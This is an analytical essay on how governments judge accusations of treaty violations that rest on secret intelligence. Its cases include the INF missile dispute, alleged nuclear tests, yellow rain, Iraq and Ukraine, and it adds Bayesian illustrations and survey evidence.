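Many of the governments an accuser would need to persuade belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Before the review conference, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) predicted in *Nuclear Testing* that the United States would seek a broad expression of concern about China's alleged testing. They thought the non-aligned states were "certain not to criticize China based on US claims".

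That may not have been a judgement on the evidence. The same group had been reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification of the test ban in 2023, which Russia did openly, by passing a law, and which nobody disputed. Better proof of a secret act might therefore not have persuaded these states to criticise it either.

The non-aligned states were more willing to criticise the United States. In their working paper for the conference, they condemned any move toward resuming nuclear tests and expressed "deep concern" about recent announcements. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira read this as aimed at Washington. President Trump had publicly ordered new tests, so here too they were responding to something they could see for themselves.

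The United States had also isolated itself on the treaty before it accused China. In October 2025, the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the test ban received 168 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports that the United States cast the one vote against, the first ever, and that China and Russia voted in favour. The United States explained that it was not pursuing ratification. The vote came before the 2026 charge, so it cannot measure how states received it, but it does mean that China had the better voting record on the test ban when DiNanno asked the world to condemn a Chinese breach of it.

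Yeaw acknowledged in Geneva that some countries might not fully trust American assessments, and said he believed that "more will be coming". Mukhatzhanova and Alvira could not tell whether he meant more American evidence or support from other governments.

### A missile that Russia said did not exist

The United States did persuade its allies to accept an earlier accusation, that Russia had secretly built a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia called the missile the 9M729. The treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

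*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the fullest public account of how Russia hid the breach. The treaty let a country test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land, provided it meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km.

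Each test could pass as legal on its own. An observer who tracked a flight of, for example, 2,000 km from a fixed stand might have taken it for a test of a naval missile, and a 400 km flight from a truck looked like a test of a permitted short-range weapon. Together the tests gave Russia a ground-launched missile of forbidden range, but only someone who knew that both flights used the same missile could see the breach. Russia was also developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought Russia expected that work to serve as cover. So observers could detect the flights, but proving the violation still took good intelligence.

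The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 and began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011. They raised it with Russia several times in 2013. In July 2014, the State Department declared in its compliance report that Russia was violating the treaty, but did not describe the missile involved or cite any evidence.

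At that point the public knew roughly as little about the charge as it would later know about Russia's alleged nuclear tests. The next few compliance reports added only small details. In November 2016, the two countries discussed the charge in the treaty's dispute body, the Special Verification Commission, without progress. Russia appears to have deployed the missile the following month.

American officials told Russia much more than they told the public. The State Department's 2018 report listed what they had handed over, including the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies that built the missile and its launcher, and Russia's internal designation for the launcher vehicle. Russia already knew these facts, but learning that the United States knew them too might have helped it look for the source. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United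 States had detected the breach.

The missile's name stayed secret until late 2017. The Diplomat (2018) reports that a senior Trump administration official confirmed it in a speech that December. Coats said that Russia did not admit the missile existed until the United States published the name. Russia then argued that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty.

A missile's name is a small thing to disclose, but once an accuser has used the accused government's own name for the missile, that government can hardly keep claiming not to know which one is meant. The long delay in releasing the name may still have been justified, since an internal Russian designation could have come from an informant or an intercepted message, and releasing it could have exposed the source.

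### The allies decide

On 20 October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and also China, which had never been bound by the treaty and was building missiles of the range it banned. The announcement put European governments in a difficult position, because they wanted to keep the treaty and the missiles it banned mostly threatened them.

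In a letter to parliament on 27 November, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers said the Netherlands could independently confirm that Russia had developed the 9M729 and was now introducing it, and that the missile had a range of more than 500 km. They said this finding would be the basis for Dutch policy on the matter. They also confirmed one part of the American account, that Russia had denied the missile's existence to the United States until 2017 and then changed its explanation.

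Members of parliament wanted to know more, and at a committee meeting two days later the foreign minister, Stef Blok, told them that the Dutch intelligence services had their own information but that describing it would reveal how they worked (*Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, Tweede Kamer, 2019). Dutch voters who distrusted American intelligence now had their own government's word as well, but they could not examine the evidence behind either government's claim.

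The Dutch confirmation added some credibility to the accusation. The Netherlands wanted the treaty to survive, and confirming the breach made it easier for the United States to leave. A government is more believable when it announces a finding against its own interest than when it gains from the finding. However, the Dutch services may have relied partly on material from the United States, and outsiders cannot tell how independent the two assessments were.

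Coats travelled to Brussels that week to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. His office published his account of the flight tests on 30 November. On 4 December, the alliance's foreign ministers wrote in the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* that "Allies have concluded" that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and that they strongly supported the American finding of a material breach.

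The ministers presented the conclusion as the allies' own. It is unclear how many allies had checked it, since most NATO members have small intelligence services and the ministers did not mention separate national assessments in their statement. Alan Duncan, a British minister, later told parliament that his government fully supported the finding, in an answer reproduced by the British disarmament group CND. He cited NATO's declaration but did not claim that British intelligence had confirmed the breach.

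Politicians who agreed about the missile still disagreed about how to respond. Blok told the committee that the world was better off with the treaty, and a member of his party called American withdrawal the wrong course. On the day of NATO's endorsement, the US secretary of state gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

### Russia's display

Russia denied the charge throughout. In November 2018, its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the 9M729 was an upgraded version of a permitted missile. He said Russia had launched it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km. That is just inside the limit, and outsiders could not tell whether the missile had carried a full load of fuel.

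At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly farther than permitted. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Eight days later, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Its officers said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted model because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system.

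American and NATO officials did not attend. They considered the event a publicity exercise and argued that a canister on the ground could not show how far the missile inside would fly. They were right about this, since range depends on the engine and fuel. But their absence let Russia say that it had offered openness and been ignored, which may have mattered to governments that were still undecided.

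The United States suspended its part in the treaty on 2 February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In Carnegie and Carson's terms, the incrimination benefit was only partial. The evidence persuaded allied governments to side with the United States, and NATO began to consider stronger air defences and more surveillance, but Russia kept its missiles.

### What other states did with the same evidence

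On 21 December 2018, Russia asked the UN General Assembly to adopt a resolution calling for the treaty's preservation. The Assembly rejected it by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance*. TASS listed the United States, the European Union countries, Japan, Turkey, Israel and Ukraine among the opponents. China, Iran, Syria, Russia's military allies and some Latin American countries voted in favour.

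The resolution did not ask whether Russia had broken the treaty, so the numbers measure belief only roughly. The reasons that delegates gave are more useful:

| Country | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Against | Understood Russia to be in breach, consistent with its aggression against neighbours |
| New Zealand | Against | The text avoided critical issues, and the two parties should discuss compliance |
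| Switzerland | Abstained | Violations had become more evident, but both parties should preserve the treaty |
| Argentina, Peru | Abstained | The matter was for the two parties |
| Philippines | Abstained | Broadly agreed with the text, but distrust overshadowed it |
| Viet Nam | In favour | Supported peace and dialogue |

Malaysia's delegate came closest to addressing the evidence, saying that his country was "in no position to decide" whether the alleged violation had occurred. By then the United States had published the missile's name and an account of its flight tests, and a whole alliance had endorsed the charge, but none of this gave Malaysia a way to check it.

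Most of the other abstainers who spoke did not mention the evidence. The quality of the proof would hardly have mattered to Argentina and Peru, because they thought a treaty between two countries was those countries' business. But nearly every government has signed the test ban, so a third state cannot so easily call a violation of it somebody else's affair.

An earlier vote allows a rough comparison. In October 2018, before Coats gave his account and NATO endorsed the charge, Russia tried to put its text on the agenda of the Assembly's disarmament committee. The attempt failed with 31 votes in favour, 55 against and 54 abstentions, according to Inquirer's *Russia loses in vote to criticize US leaving missile treaty*. By the later vote, the share voting against Russia had fallen from 39 to 28 percent, and the share voting with it had risen from 22 to 26 percent.

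The October vote was procedural, and some delegates may have opposed adding a late item whatever they thought of the missile. Russia's own representative said that many of those who voted against adding it wanted to keep the treaty. The comparison therefore can't show that the new evidence backfired, but it is also no evidence that a detailed public account and NATO's backing won over many governments outside the alliance.

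### Why did allies accept one charge and not the others?

The three accusations differed in several ways at once:

| | Russia's missile | Russia's nuclear tests | China's nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direct public charge | 2014 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Main details published | Name, maker, pattern of flight tests | None about individual tests | Date, time, magnitude, station |
| What others could observe | Flights, production, deployed launchers | Activity at the site, perhaps no signal | Activity at the site and a faint tremor |
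| Ally citing its own intelligence | Netherlands | None known | None known |
| Joint endorsement by allies | NATO, 2018 | None known | None known |

Independent checking is the best-supported explanation for the allies' acceptance. The Dutch ministers wrote that they would base their policy on their own finding, and they announced it only after they had the intelligence, although they had been pressing Russia about the missile since 2013. This is direct evidence for the Dutch government, but independent checking is only a reasonable guess for the other NATO members, some of which may have relied on the Dutch or American finding.

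Allies could check the claim about the missile because an army has to test a cruise missile over long distances, build it in numbers, train crews and move launchers to bases, which gives several countries' satellites, radars and informants repeated chances to notice it. A very small nuclear test is over in an instant, inside a tunnel, and may never happen again. Even a capable ally that missed it at the time may have only the faint seismic record that everyone else has.

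The years of private briefings probably helped, but time alone is not enough. NATO endorsed the missile charge a little over four years after the United States first made it in public. By 2026 the charge about Russia's nuclear tests had been public for longer than that and still had no known endorsement. Coats's trip to Brussels cannot explain the Dutch confirmation, because the ministers announced it on the same day he told reporters he was going. The Dutch services may have learned from earlier briefings where to look.

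Publishing more detail does not seem to have been decisive either. NATO gave its endorsement four days after Coats's public account, but its member governments had access to secret briefings and did not need that account, though it may have helped them explain the decision at home. The details released about China's alleged test brought no known endorsement.

Loyalty and self-interest are harder to rule out. Blok told parliament that the first task at the NATO meeting was to show unity, so some ministers may have signed for the sake of the alliance. But if loyalty or hostility to Russia had been enough, the same governments could have endorsed the testing claim six months later, since it came from the same accuser and was also against Russia.

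The stakes also differed. Missiles that could hit European cities mattered more to NATO members than a tiny explosion in the Arctic. And by December 2018, Trump had already said that he would leave the INF Treaty, so endorsing the charge could do it little further harm. In 2019 and 2026, endorsing the American charge could still have harmed the test ban. Britain and France support the ban, and either might have believed the charge but kept quiet to avoid giving Washington a reason to resume testing. Only one accusation succeeded and two did not, which is too few to tell whether allies held back for this reason or because they lacked independent proof.

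The United States has since returned to private diplomacy with China. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had been quietly holding talks with Beijing about its arsenal, amid doubts that China was complying with the test ban. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October American officials were pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. The detailed public case against China came before these talks, whereas most of the private work with Russia and with allies over the Russian missile came before the detailed public case. Allies who want to check the claim about China therefore have to start from an event already six years old.

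## How should a government weigh evidence it is not shown?

A government that cannot check an accusation still has to decide how much to believe it. Accusers protecting a source and accusers with a weak case both say their evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot tell them apart just by their refusal to share it.

Slate's *Trust but Verify—if You Can* (2017) considered three possible reasons why the United States was accusing other countries of cyberattacks without publishing much proof. Officials might have had little evidence beyond what private security firms had already gathered, or they might have wanted to look knowledgeable. They might also have been so afraid of exposing a source, and so sure that people would take their word, that they saw no need to publish. The article leaned towards this last explanation, but the refusal to publish was consistent with all three.

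### An accusation as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps show what an outsider should ask. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a third state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the accused has cheated. This is its *prior*, the belief it holds before anyone makes a charge, and it might rest on the accused's past conduct and on what cheating would gain it. Suppose also that the accuser would speak out with probability 0.6 if the charge were true. The figure is below 1 because the accuser might miss the violation or decide to keep quiet about it. If the charge were false, the accuser would still make it with probability 0.2, through bad intelligence or a wish to damage a rival. Once the third state hears the accusation, its belief should be

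(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

Out of 100 such situations, the accused has cheated in 20, and the accuser speaks out in 12 of those. The accused is innocent in the other 80, and the accuser speaks out in 16 of those. So 12 of the 28 accusations are true. An accusation raises the third state's estimate that the accused cheated from 20% to about 43%, but it is still more likely to be false than true, because innocence was four times as common as cheating to begin with.

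Now suppose the accuser wants to leave the treaty and needs a reason. If this raises the chance of a false accusation from 0.2 to 0.4, there are 32 false accusations for every 12 true ones, and belief that a violation occurred rises to only about 27 percent. Even if the secret evidence is as good as before, the accusation is weaker evidence of a violation because the accuser is more likely to make it when no violation has occurred.

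Corroboration can restore much of the lost confidence in an accusation. Suppose the third state finds a separate piece of evidence that is five times as likely to turn up if the accused is guilty as if it is innocent. If the accuser has no special motive, odds of guilt of 12 to 16 become 60 to 16, or about 79 percent. If the accuser has a motive, 12 to 32 becomes 60 to 32, or about 65 percent.

The starting belief matters as much as any of this:

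| Prior | Accusation, no special motive | Accusation, motive to accuse | No special motive, plus corroboration | Motive, plus corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 44% | 28% |
| 20% | 43% | 27% | 79% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 94% | 88% |

Two governments can hear the same accusation, trust the accuser equally and honestly end up at 14 and 75 percent.

A government should weigh the refusal to show evidence separately. If accusers with a true charge withhold their evidence 70 percent of the time, and accusers with a false one do so 90 percent of the time, the refusal lowers belief in the charge from 43 percent to about 37. The drop is small because accusers with true charges often have real secrets to protect. But suppose the accuser also withholds something it could safely disclose, such as its level of confidence, which the United States left out of its 2019 charge against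 Russia. If accusers with a true charge would withhold that only 30 percent of the time, and those with a false one 90 percent, belief falls from 43 percent to 20, which cancels the effect of the accusation. An outsider should therefore give more weight to whether the withheld information needs to be secret than to the fact that it was withheld.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. A government can estimate its own prior, but it can only guess how likely a rival government is to make a false charge, because that depends on the rival's honesty and competence.

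A motive to accuse may also make true accusations more frequent, because the accuser now publishes real violations it would once have kept quiet about. If the motive raises the chance of an accusation from 0.6 to 0.8 when there is a violation, and from 0.2 to 0.4 when there is none, an outsider's belief in the violation settles at 33 percent. It would settle at 27 percent if only the chance of a false accusation rose. So a motive should lower an outsider's confidence, but by less than the accused will claim.

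A false accusation may be a lie or an honest mistake, and the two call for different checks. Asking who benefits may help to catch a lie, but it won't reveal that a sincere analyst has misread a photograph. An accusation may also be partly true, as when a state has conducted an underground experiment but not a forbidden one.

The corroboration must also be independent, because five agencies repeating one informant's story provide only one piece of evidence. Commercial satellites can sometimes provide independent corroboration. In 2021 private researchers used them to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, then all but confirmed the find on Twitter. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that the US government had probably known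 about the silos for some time and could discuss them once doing so no longer risked exposing its own methods.

But the pictures came from Planet, an American company. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Planet agreed to withhold its images of the Middle East indefinitely at the US government's request. A third state that checks an American claim against American commercial pictures should ask whether a picture contradicting the claim would have reached that state.

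Corroboration is often much weaker than the factor of five in the example, as it was with the tremor near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Suppose a muffled nuclear test would leave a signal like that 80 percent of the time, and that analysts searching a day without a test would find a similar signal 60 percent of the time, which is plausible in a region with about a dozen small seismic events a day. The tremor would then raise a government's belief that a test took place from 43 percent to only 50 percent.

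### Keeping score

An outsider can base its guess about the accuser on how earlier accusations turned out. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) builds this into a model in which each audience member counts how often a source has been right and wrong. The ratio of right to wrong takes the place of the earlier 0.6 over 0.2. An accusation from a source that has been right three times as often as wrong moves a 20 percent belief to 43 percent, as before. If the source has been wrong more often than right, belief falls, because the audience treats the accusation as evidence that the claim is false.

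The audience also revises its opinion of the accuser. The source with three correct charges and one mistake has an expected accuracy of 75 percent. If it then makes a charge that the audience had given a 20 percent chance of being true, its expected accuracy in the model falls to about 69 percent, because the audience still thinks the charge is probably wrong. That figure rises to 80 percent if events later confirm the charge and falls to 60 percent if they refute it.

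An accuser who makes a surprising charge immediately loses some credibility, even if the charge is true, and regains it only when the charge is confirmed. If the charge concerns a tiny nuclear test in a tunnel, that may never happen. Three accusations over forty years show how differently an accuser's credibility can be judged.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told the Berlin Press Association that the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi. The allegation was dramatic, as Tucker (2001) says in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, since a 1972 international convention had banned toxin weapons. Bowman (1983), in a briefing for Congress, explained that the full charge was that chemical weapons had been used in Afghanistan, and both chemical and toxin weapons in Laos and Cambodia.

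The United States offered some public evidence for its accusation. Hmong villagers from Laos said that aircraft had sprayed a yellow substance on their homes and crops, and that people who touched it vomited, bled and blistered. American officials announced that samples from the region contained trichothecenes, a family of fungal toxins.

Because physical samples existed, other scientists could look for another explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued that the yellow spots on leaves were honeybee droppings. If so, villagers could have seen real spots and suffered real illnesses without any attack. Bee droppings do not explain the reported toxins, and whether those findings were correct is a separate question about the laboratory work.

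*Yellow Rain Affair*, a later chapter that Meselson co-wrote, reports that the evidence for toxin attacks was discredited or could not be confirmed when examined more carefully. It also accuses the government of dismissing and withholding contrary evidence and of doing without independent review. Meselson was a party to the dispute, which is a reason to discount his verdict somewhat. But the chapter draws on many government records that began to be released in 1986 under the Freedom of Information Act, and other researchers can read them.

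The United States never withdrew the yellow rain charge. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), published by an association that records the memories of American diplomats, notes that the dispute continues. The episode is therefore hard to use in judging the American record, because a sceptical government has counted it as a mistake since the 1980s and Washington never has. The CIA handled the 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya better, though slowly, by stating publicly that the event was not nuclear. An outsider can learn something about an accuser from whether it has ever withdrawn a charge.

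### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003 another secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the UN Security Council recordings of Iraqi officers that American intelligence had intercepted. He also showed satellite photographs, and drawings of mobile biological weapons laboratories based on an Iraqi defector's description. The United States has released nothing comparable about Russian or Chinese nuclear tests.

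The accusation was still wrong. After the invasion in March, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the defector turned out to have invented the laboratories. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong", according to Carroll's *Public Doubts "Smarts" of U.S. Intelligence Community*, written for the polling company Gallup.

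Powell's exhibits had all come through one government, which chose them. A writer with experience of intelligence work wrote in Columbia Gorge News in July 2026 that agencies keep reports of every quality, including ones they later contradict or discount, so their files almost certainly hold something that appears to support nearly any serious allegation. An accuser who can pick from thousands of reports will find a suggestive one whether or not the charge is true, so seeing it should change the audience's view very little. The Security Council would have learned more from the reports that pointed the other way and the analysts' reasons for rejecting them.

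The timing of official warnings about Iraq's weapons did give outsiders one clue. Carnegie Endowment (2003) traced these warnings over five years and found that concern was fairly low from 1998 to 2001, rose steeply in 2002, peaked as the war began, and then declined. A steep rise can reflect new intelligence, but it can also reflect an effort to win support for a new policy. According to the same analysis, senior officials' public statements went well beyond what the agencies agreed on. The Strategist's *Presenting intelligence*, from an Australian policy institute, lists the loss of nuance in public presentation as one of the standing risks of releasing intelligence, with Iraq as an example.

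Arsenault and Castells report in *Conquering the Minds, Conquering Iraq* that more than 18 months after the official end of the war, half of Americans still wrongly believed either that the weapons had been found or that Iraq had a developed programme to make them. Yet Carroll found that by the time of the commission's report, fewer than half had confidence in the intelligence agencies, and half thought the Bush administration had deliberately misled them. Public belief in an accusation can evidently persist even when trust in the accuser is low.

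### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Allied governments still remembered Iraq in November 2021, when Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told NATO's intelligence chiefs in Brussels that Russia might be about to launch a massive invasion of Ukraine. The head of Britain's MI6 backed her, but most of those present were sceptical, according to *The Phone Call* (2026), a *Taipei Times* reprint of a *Guardian* investigation based on more than 100 interviews.

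President Biden ordered his officials to share as much as they could with allies and to make some of it public. Officials from different agencies could object to any item before its release, to protect sources and methods. One European official recalled getting a classified American briefing and reading the same information in *The New York Times* a few hours later. The foreword to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a US Army War College study, says that many practitioners and scholars saw the disclosure campaign as revolutionary.

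The Americans often hid where the most sensitive material had come from. "You have to take our word for it," one European foreign minister remembered them saying. In a heated discussion, the minister told Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, that he or she had been among those who believed the Americans in 2003. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that none of the withheld material would have changed anyone's mind. Both accounts may be accurate, because the allies could have seen every important fact and still lacked the details about its origin that they needed to judge how much weight it deserved.

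Iraq may explain less of the doubt in 2022 than participants remember. Most of the French officials in charge that year had been far from power in 2003, and France had since worked closely with American and British intelligence against terrorism. The French ambassador in Kyiv said his country had the same information about the troops but interpreted Putin's thinking differently. A British official thought the Europeans had started by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't. The two sides therefore had different priors. If a government initially gives an accusation a 5 percent chance of being true and trusts the accuser fairly well, the accusation raises its estimate to only 14 percent.

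The Europeans had a reasonable argument for a low prior on an invasion. Russian planners expected 10 percent of Ukrainians to resist, and even that would have been about four million people, far too many for the force on the border. The Europeans concluded that Putin wouldn't attempt something so likely to fail. They were right that the plan was flawed, but Putin attempted it anyway. Anyone who argues that a state would not secretly test a nuclear weapon because it would gain so little risks the same mistake, since the state's leaders may see the gains differently.

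Independent evidence persuaded some governments but not others. Poland had also doubted that Russia would invade on a large scale, partly because the Russian troops in Belarus looked weak. It revised its view in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about those troops. The Dutch had similarly accepted the charge about Russia's banned missile once their own services confirmed it. In Ukraine, border guards intercepted a report from a Chechen commander in Belarus that his men would soon be in Kyiv. A well-informed source said that President Zelenskiy was shown the recording and remained unconvinced. He had worried for months that talk of war would wreck the economy, so he had more to lose than Poland did by believing the warning.

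Some of the public claims were much thinner than the private briefings. On 3 February 2022 the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said Russia was planning to stage fake Ukrainian attacks as a pretext for invasion, possibly with a propaganda video showing explosions and corpses (transcript in State Department 2022). When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the declassified information, Price replied that he had just delivered it. "That's not evidence, Ned. That's you saying it," Lee answered (Mediaite, *Reporter GRILLS State Department Spox on Russia Claims*), and he brought up Iraq's weapons. Price said the department protects sources and methods and declassifies information only when it is confident in it (Michigan Public, *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine*, 2022). He also suggested that people who doubted the American and British governments could find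 solace in what the Russians were putting out.

Lee had a point, whatever happened afterwards. If no staged attack had followed, Price could have said that exposing the plan had stopped it, so the absence of an attack can't show that a warning like this was wrong.

Russia's invasion on 24 February settled the larger question. A month later, Riemer (2022) judged in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* that the disclosures had helped unite other countries against Russia but had not deterred the Kremlin. American officials told the *Guardian* that many partner services gained new respect for the CIA, though those officials are hardly neutral, and the respect may not have survived the change of president. The intelligence record is also mixed, because American and British intelligence correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within weeks.

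Some of this credit should carry over to an accusation of secret nuclear testing, because many of the same agencies collect and judge the intelligence. But when the invasion was forecast, anyone could see tens of thousands of troops on commercial images, and within months everyone knew whether the forecast was right. Analysts whose forecasts can be checked against events also learn regularly where they go wrong, while those who judge what happened in a sealed tunnel get almost no such feedback.

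### Does released intelligence change public opinion?

Secrecy may make information more persuasive at home. *The Secrecy Heuristic* describes three experiments on American foreign policy decisions. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they rated documents presented as coming from the State Department and the National Security Council as better when the documents were labeled secret. In the third, they thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information. The researchers later wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of information simply because it is secret.

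This conflicts with the Bayesian example, in which withholding evidence slightly lowers belief. But the participants could read the material and knew it was secret, while the audience for an accusation usually gets only the conclusion. The experiments therefore do not show that "we have classified proof" would impress the same people.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines a situation closer to how intelligence often reaches the public. In two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, messages from anonymous officials raised support for a government's covert action more than messages from named officials. The effect arose because people inferred that the operation would succeed, and it did not depend on the party of the source or the audience. However, supporting a secret operation by one's own government is different from believing an accusation against another government.

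Trust in the intelligence agencies follows party lines. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *2023–2024 Survey Public Attitudes US Intelligence* reports that in surveys from 2021 to 2024, more than seven in ten Americans who approved of President Biden called the intelligence community vital, compared with about half of those who disapproved. Those who disapproved were also two to three times as likely to call it a threat to civil liberties. A president who releases intelligence is therefore probably talking mostly to people already inclined to believe it.

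To test how accusations affect opinion abroad, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. They call these countries global swing states because none of them sides firmly with the West or its adversaries. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and a third read the same sentence with the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the accuser. Without seeing any evidence, all of them then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

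On average the American accusation made people less likely to believe the charge, while the court's had almost no effect. The averages hide large differences between people. Before the experiment, Chaudoin and Lim had asked respondents how likely they thought Russian violations were and how far they trusted each accuser, and they split each country's sample at the middle on both questions:

| Respondents' starting view | Change after US accusation, in points | Change after ICC accusation, in points |
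|---|---|---|
| Russia probably guilty, low trust in accuser | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| Russia probably guilty, high trust in accuser | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Russia probably innocent, low trust in accuser | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Russia probably innocent, high trust in accuser | −0.3 | +2.8 |

The two large American effects have strong statistical support. The court's effects, −3.0 and +2.8, are each borderline, but the difference between them has strong support. The court's results fit the model. People who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt moved towards believing the charge, while people who distrusted the court and had already believed the charge moved away from it.

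The American accusation persuaded no group, including people with high trust in the United States. One reason may be that "high" only means in the upper half for that country. Average trust in the United States was 36 out of 100 in Turkey and 44 in Indonesia, so some people in the upper half may not have trusted the United States much. Trust in the court was 5 to 18 points higher in all four countries.

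Trust in the accusers also changed after they made the same accusation, falling by about 1.5 points for the United States and rising by about 1.8 for the court. These changes go beyond the model, in which an accuser should gain credit with people who already believe the charge.

These shifts are small and came from a single sentence. The respondents had already seen two and a half years of news about the war, so many of them learned nothing new from the sentence. No group saw evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether publishing some would have made the American accusation persuasive. It does show that the same words can have opposite effects depending on who says them, and that repeating an accusation without evidence to a distrustful audience may be worse than saying nothing.

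Other studies that Chaudoin and Lim review complicate this. Morse and Pratt (2025) surveyed the American public and 300 elite respondents around the world, and found that people were generally less willing to punish a country once it had answered the charge. A rebuttal by an international organisation reversed part of this effect. China's and Russia's denials therefore probably help them. Cohen and Powers (2024) found that accusations from the wronged country had weak effects because people thought that country less credible.

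### From publics to governments

Researchers often survey the public because ministers and intelligence chiefs rarely fill in questionnaires. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries about decisions made with the help of AI, defends this practice when there is no theoretical reason to expect elites to want something different from the public. There are good reasons to expect a difference when an accusation rests on secret evidence, because a government may have its own intelligence or a private briefing from the accuser, and it faces the diplomatic consequences of agreeing.

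In Chaudoin and Lim's four countries, citizens' trust in the United States was a poor guide to their governments' choices. Indians trusted the United States most, at 68 out of 100, but India abstained on the 2022 UN resolutions condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Turks trusted it least, yet Turkey voted for the resolutions and sent Ukraine drones. Support for sanctions was highest among South Africans, whose government abstained and imposed none. Four countries are too few to establish a rule, and governments did not need secret evidence to know that Russia had invaded.

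Public opinion matters more to what a government is prepared to say. A minister who privately accepts an American charge may not want to endorse it publicly if American backing would make voters doubt it. Chaudoin and Lim recommend that governments in this position pass their accusations through international organisations. They suspect that people trusted the court more than the United States because they assumed that lawyers had weighed the evidence before the court spoke, and did not assume this about the United States. Their survey did not test this. If they are right, an organisation that repeated an accuser's claim without examining the secret evidence would soon lose that trust.

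## Can evidence be shared without being published?

A government that cannot publish its evidence can still show it to an international organisation in confidence, or rely on it to request an inspection under a treaty. It can also propose that the two sides take new measurements together, so that nobody has to judge the secret evidence.

| Route | Who sees the secret evidence | What the accuser protects | How it can fail |
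|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential submission | A few officials of an international organisation | Its sources and methods, except from those officials | Leaks, distrust of the organisation, selective sharing |
| Treaty inspection | The governments that vote on the request | Whatever it can leave out of the request | Too few votes, or a treaty that is not in force |
| Joint measurement | Nobody | Everything | The accused refuses, or nothing is left to measure |

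### Confidential submission

Carnegie and Carson compare an organisation that can receive secrets safely to a bank vault. Such an organisation needs a *confidentiality system*, meaning rules and facilities for using sensitive information without releasing it, and a reputation for impartial technical judgement. A government first shares its evidence, perhaps by sending a team to brief a few senior officials, who lock any papers in a safe. The organisation's staff then check the evidence and publish their conclusion without the details that would expose the evidence's source.

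Confidentiality rules changed what the United States would share with the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Washington supported the court but at first resisted giving it intelligence about senior leaders. Carnegie and Carson write that the court then adopted procedures to protect confidential material, including more closed hearings. American officials afterwards handed over intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

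In the earlier invented sanctions example, publishing the derived facts about a nuclear test brought the accuser a net gain of 17 units. Suppose the accuser instead submits the evidence confidentially to an organisation whose endorsement would raise the chance of joint action from 10 to 40 percent, and the risk of a leak reduces the gain by 10 units. The net gain is then 20, so confidential submission is better. But if other governments distrust the organisation and the chance rises only to 30 percent, the net gain falls to 10, and the accuser should publish the derived facts.

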